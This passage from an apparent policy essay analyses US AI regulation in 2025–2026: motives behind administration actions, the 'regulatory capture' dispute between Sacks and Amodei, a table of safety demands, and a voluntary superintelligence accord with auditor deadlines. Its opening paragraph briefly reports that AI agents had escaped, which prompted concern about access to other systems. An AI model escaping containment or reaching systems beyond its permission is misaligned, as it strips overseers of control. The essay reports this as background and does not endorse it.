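More capable models are the best explanation for the administration's first move in 2026, because officials gave that reason and the move came before the letter. Agents' escapes explain the later urgency and the wording about access to other systems. Because of the escapes, the employees were also writing about something that had already happened rather than a prediction, which may be why more than a thousand people were willing to sign.

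Fear of job losses had more influence in Congress than in the White House. In October 2025 Sanders published a Senate staff report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years, and he was attacking the industry's owners long before he talked about superintelligence. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported that voters in the midterm elections had shown they were "unhappy about AI". Politicians could want to restrain the companies because of either jobs or extinction, so no one could tell from a vote for the bill which concern mattered more.

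Competition with China has mostly had the opposite effect. It gave the June letter-writers an argument for releasing a model, and it gives any president a reason not to make American companies wait. It can also justify oversight, since a government that sees a model as a strategic asset will want to inspect it early. That may be why Trump's order gave the National Security Agency a central role. Competition with China helps explain why his administration asked for access but not for a slowdown.

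### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that Anthropic wanted rules to protect it from competitors. Sacks had made the same accusation in October 2025, so it was not specific to this plan. Other conservatives were suspicious too. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

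In 2025 Amodei had replied to Sacks that Anthropic had no interest in damaging startups, because it sells its models to thousands of them. He added that SB 53, which the company supported, exempted firms with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties. In the new essay he also described steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. His reply to Sacks is reasonable about small customers, but it is less reassuring about rivals that are large enough to compete with Anthropic yet less able to absorb the cost of complying.

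Whether regulation favours the leading companies depends on the rule. Suppose an annual audit costs $5 million. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent of it on the audit, while one with $600 million would spend about 0.8 percent, or 17 times the share. Audits therefore favour the biggest firms, though only slightly in this example. A compulsory wait before developers can use a stronger model to help build the next one would delay whoever has the strongest model and give everyone else time to catch up. A leading company would have little reason to request that if its only aim were to stay ahead. Unless foreign developers accepted the same rule, however, the companies catching up could be Chinese, and on that point Sacks's side has the stronger case.

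The charge is also little help in judging the warnings themselves. Critics said in 2023 that extinction talk helped the industry avoid regulation, while Sacks says it helps the industry obtain regulation. A company might hope for either, depending on the rules. But the signatories of the statements included university scientists with nothing to sell, and the employees who signed in July were asking for tools that could slow their own work.

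### Demands, promises and duties

Most of what the signatories requested has not happened in the United States, and the exceptions have tended to be voluntary or short-lived.

| Demand | First case, 2023–25 | Second case, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or slow development | Ignored | Proposed by company heads and in a bill |
| Track computing power | Compulsory for under 15 months | Not part of the accord |
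| Outside audits or tests | Promised by companies; SB 1047 would have required audits | Promised by companies, with a deadline |
| Liability for harm | In SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed | Not part of the accord |
| A new regulator | None | In the Sanders–Casar bill |
| A ban on superintelligence | Not yet a demand | In the Sanders–Casar bill |
| An international effort on pacing tools | Not yet a demand | Not part of the accord |

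Biden and Trump both started with promises from companies. The 2023 commitments were explicitly "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and Biden made part of them compulsory three months later. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) calls the companies' agreement with Trump "morally binding". The agreement creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but it left open the possibility of legislation.

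On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the accord. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement to hire auditors by a set date goes further than the companies' 2023 promises, but it is still not legally binding.

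Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies on how far their public behaviour matched the first set of promises, the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the other companies' scores varied widely. Companies may have done more in private than they disclosed, but outsiders get little protection from promises they cannot check. Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* argues that self-regulation failed in many ways but kept companies from using some tempting and dangerous training methods, until OpenAI reportedly used one for its Astra model.

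SB 53, the main binding measure to come out of either case, is a state law that requires large developers to disclose their plans and report incidents. It does not limit what they may build. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and could pass a stronger law. Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.
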